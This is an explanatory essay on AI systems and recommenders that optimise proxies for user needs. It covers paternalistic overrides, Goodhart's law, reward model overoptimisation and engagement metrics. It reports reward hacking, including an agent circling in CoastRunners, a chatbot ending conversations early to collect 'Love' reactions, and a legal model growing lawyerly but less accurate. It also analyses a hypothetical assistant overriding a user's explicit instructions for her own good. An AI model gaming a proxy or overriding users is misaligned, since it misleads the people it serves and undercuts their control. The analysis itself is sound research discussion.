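# Systems that claim to know users' needs better than users do: proxy failures, reflective preferences and the problem of auditing

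## What does it mean to claim to know a user's needs better than the user does?

A program that serves people needs some working idea of what is good for them. Recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post), shopping sites and AI assistants cannot measure this directly, so their developers choose something a computer can count or calculate, commonly clicks, viewing time or ratings, and build the program to produce as much of it as possible. A conversational assistant can also act on its own estimate of what a particular user needs, which may conflict with what the user has just asked for. A company that lets its product follow the estimate when the two conflict is claiming, usually implicitly, that the product knows better than the user on that point.

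The ambition to know users' needs better than they do is older than today's AI. In the 1960s Warren Teitelman argued for a philosophy called "Do What I Mean", in which a computer should work out what a user had intended to type and fix the errors, instead of executing a faulty command literally. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, recount this episode and the complaint that in practice the software did what *Teitelman* meant. The complaint applies well beyond typing errors, because any correction of a user depends on assumptions about that user, which someone else has usually made.

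### One question, three replies

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to "keep it brief, no lectures". She then writes that she plans to leave her job and open a café, and asks what she should do first. Three assistants might answer her as follows.

System A obeys. It returns five short lines on her notice period, premises, permits, insurance and start-up costs, and stops there.

System B's developers trained it on the ratings of earlier users, so it writes the reply it predicts will be rated highest. If cheerful replies have tended to rate better than sober ones, B writes a cheerful reply. Its reply is also short, and it opens with a line about how brave the plan is.

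System C sends what it infers she needs. She has mentioned rent twice but never savings, so C estimates that she is about to resign without enough money to get through a slow first winter. It sends four paragraphs on cash flow and suggests that she keep her job and try a weekend stall first. C may well be right that she doesn't have enough money.

The *target* is whatever the system is meant to serve, here the user's own good or her considered wishes. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the system optimises in the target's place. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an artificial agent trained to maximise its score, the proxy, in a racing game called CoastRunners, where the target was to finish the race. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished. Gabriel expects that a proxy will normally differ from the target when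 the objective is broad, because nobody can write down everything they care about. He warns that maximising a proxy can be disastrous even when the proxy is almost right.

A user's *stated preference* is what she says she wants. The café message contains two, one about the reply (short, no lecture) and one about her life (a café), and a system can go against the first without going against the second. Her *revealed preference* is what an observer infers she wants from her choices or actions, and it may differ from what she says. She may complain about long answers but read them to the end, or she may have spent twenty evenings on listings of empty shops and none on business loans. Her *reflective preference* is what she would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. If she had a week to consider the accounts of a few failed cafés, she might be glad of C's warning, or she might ask for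 the same short list. Whether every user has a reflective preference is disputed.

C makes a *paternalistic inference*, which means it concludes that she needs something other than what she asked for and acts on that conclusion for her good. It also carries out an *override*, an action that replaces, alters or withholds what the user requested, because it sends four paragraphs instead of the list. C could have made the same inference without an override by sending the five lines and adding a sixth that pointed out she had not mentioned savings and offered to go through them.

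### Where correction of the user begins

The three assistants differ in what their developers want them to follow. Gabriel distinguishes six things an assistant could follow, and orders them so that each is meant to fix a fault in the one before.

| The AI aligns with | Meaning | In the café case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what the person tells it to do | Five lines, even if the list leaves out the one item that would sink the café |
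| Expressed intentions | It does what the person means | Five lines, but with the permit deadline, since "no lectures" hardly means "no deadlines" |
| Revealed preferences | It does what her behaviour suggests she prefers | A long reply, if she reads long replies to the end |
| Informed preferences | It does what she would want if she were rational and informed | The warning about savings, if she would want it once she knew the costs |
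| Interest or well-being | It does what is objectively best for her | Advice to keep the job, if security would do more for her life than the café |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, by the lights of the individual or of society | Advice that also counts her family and the staff she would hire |

A system that follows plain instructions can take them too literally, which Gabriel illustrates with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Following intentions avoids that problem, but a person can intend something because of a false belief. Behaviour is useful because a system can observe it and economists have long worked with it, but it is also misleading. People choose things that harm them through ignorance, addiction or impatience, and they have preferences about how other people should live. Those who have had little also learn to want little, so a system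 that gives them only what they seem to want will leave them with little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

The fourth row, informed preferences, is the first in which the system corrects the user. In the first three, it defers to something she said or did, however well or badly it interprets this. Informed preferences require what Gabriel calls "a corrective lens or filter" over the preferences she shows, and he concedes that the method is no longer strictly empiricist from there on. Watching her more closely does not settle what the lens should be, so someone has to decide which of her beliefs count as errors, how much information is enough, and how she would weigh that information if she had it.

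One could reasonably object that correction starts earlier. Reading "no lectures" as "no moralising, but do mention the deadline" is already a guess about her, and Teitelman's critics would say it is the designer's guess. That is true, but she can end a guess about her meaning by saying "no, I meant it". If the system is guessing what she would want if she knew more, it can keep its guess after that answer by attributing the answer to what she doesn't know. This seems to be the real difference between the second row and the fourth.

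The assistant in the fifth row aligns with the user's well-being, so it can object to her ends as well as her means. Gabriel points out, following Hume, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, so a perfectly informed user may still want a café that loses money. Gabriel's reasons in favour of aligning with well-being include that such a system would not help people to harm themselves, and that disagreement over the core of a good life is fairly narrow. His examples of that core are health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, social relationships, a sense of self-worth and autonomy. Including autonomy creates a problem for C. If running her own life is part of what is good for the user, C has to weigh that against her financial security, and the list gives no weights.

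Gabriel prefers principles that let the user direct the system to some extent, within limits. This is roughly what the sixth row offers, though he does not pick a single row. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his account of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes to define values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. The classification has lasted despite this objection. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, treats instructions, preferences, interests and values as distinct targets, and it connects the satisfaction of preferences with reward modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In those methods, developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, fit a second model that predicts the judgements, and train the first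 to score well on the predictions. System B was trained with methods of this kind.

### When C acts paternalistically

"Paternalistic" is often just a term of abuse, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By his definition, one party acts paternalistically towards another if its act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, if it does this without the other's consent, and if it does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

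Whether C meets the first condition depends on what C does. If C sends the list and adds a line about savings, it does not meet the condition. Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy, and a single sentence that she can skip is much the same. At the other extreme, C might quietly drop the line about handing in her notice to slow her down. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, among the clear cases of interference. It makes no difference that she never notices, because the second condition is a lack of consent, which covers people who are unaware that anything is happening to them.

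The four paragraphs fall in between. She refused them in advance, but she can scroll past them and is as free to resign afterwards as before. Dworkin has a comparable case in which a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and he leaves open whether she has limited her husband's liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a looser definition of paternalism, which also covers interference with a person's decision-making, and action contrary or indifferent to her values and preferences. C's lecture fits that definition more easily, especially if it crowds out the answer she wanted. Dworkin thinks the right analysis depends on the problem at hand. For software that people consult before making decisions, the looser definition looks more useful, since such software seldom stops anyone from acting and mostly affects what they know when they act.

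The third condition is about the motive of the people who built and run C. Suppose the company notices that users with steady jobs renew their subscriptions, and tunes C to talk users out of quitting their jobs. The user receives the same four kind paragraphs. By Dworkin's definition this is no longer paternalism, because nobody is acting for her good, but she cannot tell the difference from the text.

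Dworkin also separates weak from strong paternalism, a distinction close to the one between Gabriel's fourth and fifth rows. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends. If the user wants above all to stay solvent and has misjudged the costs, C's warning is weak paternalism. A strong paternalist also interferes with ends that seem mistaken. If the user knows the odds and would still choose the café over the salary, advice that treats her choice as an error is strong paternalism, though C's reply could be worded identically in both cases.

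### Goodhart's law

C's estimate and B's predicted rating both stand in for something that neither system can observe. A well-known warning about such stand-ins comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by managing the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some disturbance was to be expected after the oil shock, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

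Goodhart stated his law at a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the bank identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to refer to the law. It holds that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In a first-person account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. So the law began as a rule of thumb, and it describes only a tendency. He does explain why it should hold. Once a target is set, the people it controls have a motive to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set it have a motive to overlook this because they want to report success.

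The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number that people try to hit, which is the proxy in the café example.) At about the same time as Goodhart, the American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar law from his work on evaluating social programmes. Much like Goodhart, he held that the more officials rely on a social statistic for their decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He added that the statistic ends up distorting the activity it was meant to track. One of his examples is a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to the test, so the scores stopped measuring learning and the lessons also got worse.

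*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, none of which requires a crude proxy. This matters for C, which is easy to mistake for the cure for B. Lyngs and colleagues illustrate the temptation with an invented meeting at a technology company whose managers want to give users what they *really* want. One manager proposes tracking what people do and occasionally asking them, on a scale of one to ten, whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another would minimise the regret that users report when they look back over their days. The company's ethicist would draw on the experience of older users or the advice of experts. Although each proposal sounds deeper than the one before, they all give the software a number to raise or lower.

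C scores replies using its estimate of what the café user needs. This estimate may well track what is good for her more closely than B's predicted rating does, but C still chooses its reply by looking for a high score. Some replies will score high because they would help her, and others because the estimate is wrong.

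## Why does optimising a measure of satisfaction stop serving users?

The harder a system searches for a high satisfaction score, the more overrated replies it finds. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which often occur together. A company that measures its users' satisfaction can run into all four, though the paper's examples come from other areas, such as school testing.

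### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because a high score is usually part merit and part luck. Users rate a reply partly on how much it helped and partly on things like their mood that day. Let U be the true benefit of a reply, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the score be P = U + noise, where the noise is also normal, has mean 0 and variance s², and is independent of U. Then the average benefit of the replies that score exactly p is

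E[U | P = p] = p / (1 + s²).

The fraction 1/(1 + s²) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real benefit. If s = 1, the share is a half, so a reply that scores 3 has an average benefit of 1.5. If s = 2, the average benefit is only 0.6. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest, since expected benefit still rises with the score and the top-scoring reply still has the highest expected benefit. The shortfall matters more when a system weighs its own noisy estimate against the user's request to decide whether to override it.

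In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads to replies unlike those on which developers checked the score. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data that users rated. A system trained on those ratings may keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

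*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a small numerical example. A model produces a good reply (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature that is abundant in the bad reply, so the three replies score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's ordinary output, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, so a developer who tested the score would probably be pleased with it. But suppose the system draws several replies and sends the one with the highest score. With four draws, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because a good reply nearly always turns up. With twenty draws it falls back to 0.73, and with a hundred it is 0.47, because by then the bad reply has usually turned up and has the highest score.

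*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone tries to increase satisfaction by changing something that correlates with it but does not cause it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on a live chat product where users could leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The developers trained the model partly on the predicted chance of such a reaction and randomly assigned users to one of three versions. Giving the prediction moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and giving it heavy weight raised the rate by 28%. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A plausible explanation is that people tend to leave Love reactions on a friendly goodbye after a good conversation, so the model can get the reaction by saying goodbye early, even if the conversation was not good. The crudest form of causal Goodhart is to manipulate the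 measure directly, for example by showing the rating box only to users who have just completed a purchase.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Suppose an assistant recommends accountants to the café owner by their satisfaction ratings. An accountant who learns this can offer clients a discount for five stars, and the ratings then partly measure discounts. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A bounty creates a new motive, but the other party may also already have an aim and use its knowledge of the measure to pursue it.

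### What happens to attributes outside the score

Even a score without any noise can fail if it leaves out something the user cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose proxy includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. They assume that:

- more of any attribute is better for the person, and each attribute has a lowest possible value
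- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another
- the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the process settled while some omitted attribute was still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free some time, money or attention, which the machine could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the process could not have settled there. The machine lowers the omitted attributes because they are the only remaining source of resources, and no hostility towards them is needed.

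Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of this model, gives a case with two attributes, restated here for an assistant. Let x be how pleasant the assistant's replies are and y how useful they are. The user values x + y. Effort is limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of either attribute takes twice as much effort as the one before. Neither attribute can fall below 0. The satisfaction score measures only x, and the assistant starts at x = 3 and y = 3.

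| Stage | Pleasantness (in the score) | Usefulness (omitted) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare effort used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of usefulness given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| All usefulness gone | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The user gains at first, while the assistant has effort to spare. After that, the assistant gives up usefulness for less and less pleasantness, though the score keeps rising. The last unit of usefulness it gives up adds only 0.08 units of pleasantness.

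Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows how far utility can fall. It assumes that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level form a compact set.) Under this assumption, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the example above, a floor of −5 for usefulness would leave the user at about −0.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility eventually fell below its starting point whichever two of these the proxy included.

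Neth objects that the floor may not be low. If the assistant in the table had started at x = 2 and y = 2, the user would have ended up slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. The compactness condition also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies clearly fail in such cases too. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the user worse off than doing nothing. This condition seems easier to test for a satisfaction score, because one can ask what the user has now that no rise in the score could replace. It applies equally to system C's estimate of the café owner's needs, which may include many more attributes than a rating and still omit one that matters.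 Neth's result covers only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm arrives.

### Rare, enormous errors

In the regression formula, a higher score always means a higher expected benefit. This depends on the noise being *thin-tailed*, which roughly means that huge errors are extremely rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. When two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

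If the noise in the formula follows a standard heavy-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, instead of a normal one, a reply that scores 3 has an expected benefit of about 1.0. A reply that scores 10 has an expected benefit of only about 0.4, compared with 5 under normal noise with s = 1, because an extremely high score is now more likely to come from a large scoring error than from a large benefit.

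Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what this means for training on human feedback. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting away from the model they started with. They measure the drift by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same replies and is zero when these agree. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score despite this penalty, with almost no drift and no more true benefit than before. It only has to give a few extremely overrated replies slightly more often. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the benefit, relaxing the penalty increases the true benefit, without limit if the benefit has no ceiling.

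They also tested some open reward models, which predict people's judgements. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. A search for text that the models overrated found only small gains on very improbable strings. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely for those models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real reward models violate it. Suppose a score is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for middling ones. Even if it is unbiased and its errors are thin-tailed, the very highest scores will go mostly to middling replies that it overrates by chance. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form,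 in which it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which raising the measure drives the goal to its lowest possible value. It also finds a harmless case, in which goal and error are jointly normal.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how far developers can optimise a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

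They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it scores higher. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
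- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gains and β the losses that overtake them. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

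Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but over-optimised by about as much. A penalty on drift worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

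Noise alone cannot explain the fall, because the regression formula never turns downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces replies outside the range the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a fall cannot happen when the errors are thin-tailed and independent, and they suspect that the errors are not independent. Replies that a proxy badly overrates may tend to have features that people dislike.

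The experiment probably understates the problem for a real assistant. Because the gold model replaced the human raters, the experiment could not measure any gap between what raters approve and what is good for them, such as when they approve of flattery (sycophancy). Gao and colleagues also judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

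### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Their theory treats training as using only the comparisons to choose among replies whose true rewards are normally distributed. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.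 The formula fitted very closely, and still fitted well when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

Because of the logarithm in the bare formula, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula also gives developers a stopping rule: K should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human judges.

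*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much steeper failure in a model trained for legal reasoning. After training, its accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. This is worrying for anyone who relies on users' satisfaction, because a client who cannot check the law must judge the answer largely by how it looks.

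On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy fell early in training, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at that point was still below 0.01. This result comes from only one model and a small test set, but it suggests that a model can get much worse while staying very close to its starting point.

### When a proxy stays safe

A developer might fairly reply that proxies are unavoidable and often work. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward rose before it fell, and Neth accepts that optimising a proxy can help in the short run. The results above support the narrower claim that a proxy stays reasonably safe as long as the system optimises it weakly, it covers most of what matters to the user, and someone keeps checking it against the target.

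Weak optimisation means sampling four replies rather than a hundred in the three-reply example, or ending a training run before the gold reward peaks. A limit on KL divergence helps to enforce this, but *Better Call Reward* shows why it can't be the only safeguard. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while keeping KL divergence low. Developers can also cap the reward, which according to Kwa and colleagues prevents the catastrophic case. A cap has a drawback where real benefits are very unequal, because one warning that saves the café owner from bankruptcy may be worth more than a thousand pleasant replies, and a capped score can hide the difference.

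Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitably built proxy is safe if the machine holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, but they admit that this is hard to arrange when those attributes are many and unknown. Using several proxies at once covers more attributes and makes it less likely that all of them miss the same one, but it doesn't help with attributes that nobody can measure.

Measuring again at intervals allows people to correct a badly chosen proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version, the person regularly replaces the proxy with one built from the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require. She then becomes better off, provided the machine moves in small steps and wastes nothing. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and that the difficulty of doing so is why a proxy was needed. He suggests a less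 demanding procedure, in which people notice only whether things are getting better or worse, stop when they get worse, and then look for a better proxy.

Regular retraining on new feedback has a similar purpose. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a training run into rounds, each with fresh human judgements, adds to the final reward in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so ten rounds add only about 3.3 times as much as two. Retraining does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

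The user's own objection is usually the easiest fresh measurement for an assistant to get, and system C wastes it if it attributes the objection to her ignorance.

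## Do clicks and time spent show what users want?

Most platforms seldom hear objections from users, but they do record what people click, how long they stay and when they come back. The usual way to interpret this record is to assume that people do what they want. This is the *revealed-preference assumption*: if someone chooses one thing when she could have had another, she prefers the thing she chose. The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. It is attractive because anyone can observe what people choose, whereas people can say they prefer documentaries even if they don't.

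On a feed, the assumption implies that a user who watches a video to the end wanted to see it, and that longer sessions mean happier users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Platforms typically combine such predictions in a weighted sum. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes a simplified formula in which a likely share counts ten times as much as a likely "like", with deductions for probable clickbait and fake accounts. So engagement dominates the score, but it isn't the only thing platforms optimise.

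Platforms have good reasons to rely on behavioural data. Every session produces it, while surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, and survey answers can be poor predictors of what people go on to do. But behaviour is ambiguous. Brown imagines a user who stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more like it, or it may only have caught his eye and he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. The log records the same twelve seconds in each case. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

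Errors like the one caused by the talking spouse may cancel out over thousands of views, because the spouse interrupts good and bad videos alike. Errors caused by videos that catch the eye or make people angry are much less likely to cancel out, because the same kinds of video cause them repeatedly, and a system that optimises viewing time will find those videos.

### An impulsive self and a considered self

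Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform that only wants to make its users happy but judges their happiness by their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user scrolls through a sequence of items such as posts or videos, and two "selves" share control over whether she continues. Four quantities describe the situation:

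- v is the average value of an item to her considered self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the outside option, the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the *span*, the probability after each item that her considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

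A session then has two phases. In the first, she is still getting something out of the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by v − W. In the second phase she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to tempt her. There are p/(1 − p) of these extra items on average. Each one gives her considered self nothing and costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives:

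- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees both phases and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish without changing anything else.

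| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The platform can observe session length but not the user's utility. As p rises from 0 to 5/6, sessions double in length, which looks like success. If p rises any further, the user stops visiting. At p = 0.9, for example, she would face nine extra items and end up with a utility of −4. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some heavy users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

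They prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. If her utility were above zero, the platform could raise p slightly, making its content more moreish and her sessions longer without driving her away. Engagement therefore keeps rising with p until the app is worth no more to her than not having it. This happens even though the platform means well and earns nothing from her extra time.

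### When longer sessions are good news

Longer sessions can also mean that the content has improved. If p is 0 again, so that impulse plays no part, and the platform finds material that holds her considered interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9, her average session is now ten items long and her utility is 10. In the table, her average session was also ten items long at p = 5/6, but her utility was 0.

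Looking at session lengths in more detail doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one feed has q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, and another has q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. In the model, swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so sessions on both feeds average six items. But if v = 4, the first feed gives the user a utility of 14 and the second gives her 2. The value of the content, v, affects whether she visits but not how long her sessions last.

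People often enjoy the content that tempts them. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting v rise with p. If v = 2 + p in the example, the user's utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is about 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Across these three points, average session length rises from 5 to 6.2 to 14.5. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only up to the peak, and session length alone doesn't show where the peak is.

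Even without impulse, a platform can lengthen sessions while leaving users worse off, by offering content that takes longer to deliver less, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, lowering v from 2 to 1.3 and raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session from five items to ten but reduces utility from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it either is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value.

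This also shows that maximising engagement does the user little harm when nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the session that would be best for her averages five items, their bound on her loss is about 0.6. They compare such a platform to a salad bowl, which a host can safely keep refilling.

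To find out which kind of platform it has, a company needs evidence from outside the session. It can check whether people visit less often as their sessions get longer. It can also insert a reminder to take a break, which gives users who were only hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. All of these tests depend on an assumption about how a break or autoplay affects people, which the company can't get from the data alone.

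### Comparing engagement with what users say

The model shows that engagement could diverge from what users want, and Milli and colleagues tested whether it does on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

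The comparison with recent tweets is useful because people choose whom to follow. If the algorithm selects angrier tweets than these accounts post on average, the choice of accounts can't fully explain the anger in people's feeds. Twitter had already found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. If engagement reflects what people want, they should also clearly prefer the tweets the algorithm selects.

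Users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the ratings vary). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, were more hostile to the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side.

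This is fairly strong evidence against equating engagement with preference in politics, but weak evidence against doing so elsewhere. Readers of the algorithm's tweets reported more happiness as well as more anger. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated a small number of tweets at one point in time. Their answers are also a proxy, since someone may say she doesn't want angry tweets because that is the respectable answer. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from these answers contained less anger, but also fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

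A newer audit suggests why engagement might be a poor guide for an algorithm. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values that users said they held. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. This suggests that people follow accounts that broadly share their values, but that the algorithm tends to favour posts from those accounts that don't match the users' values.

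The posts that people liked or reposted mostly matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, possibly because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Weighting replies this heavily can show people more posts that they disagree with.

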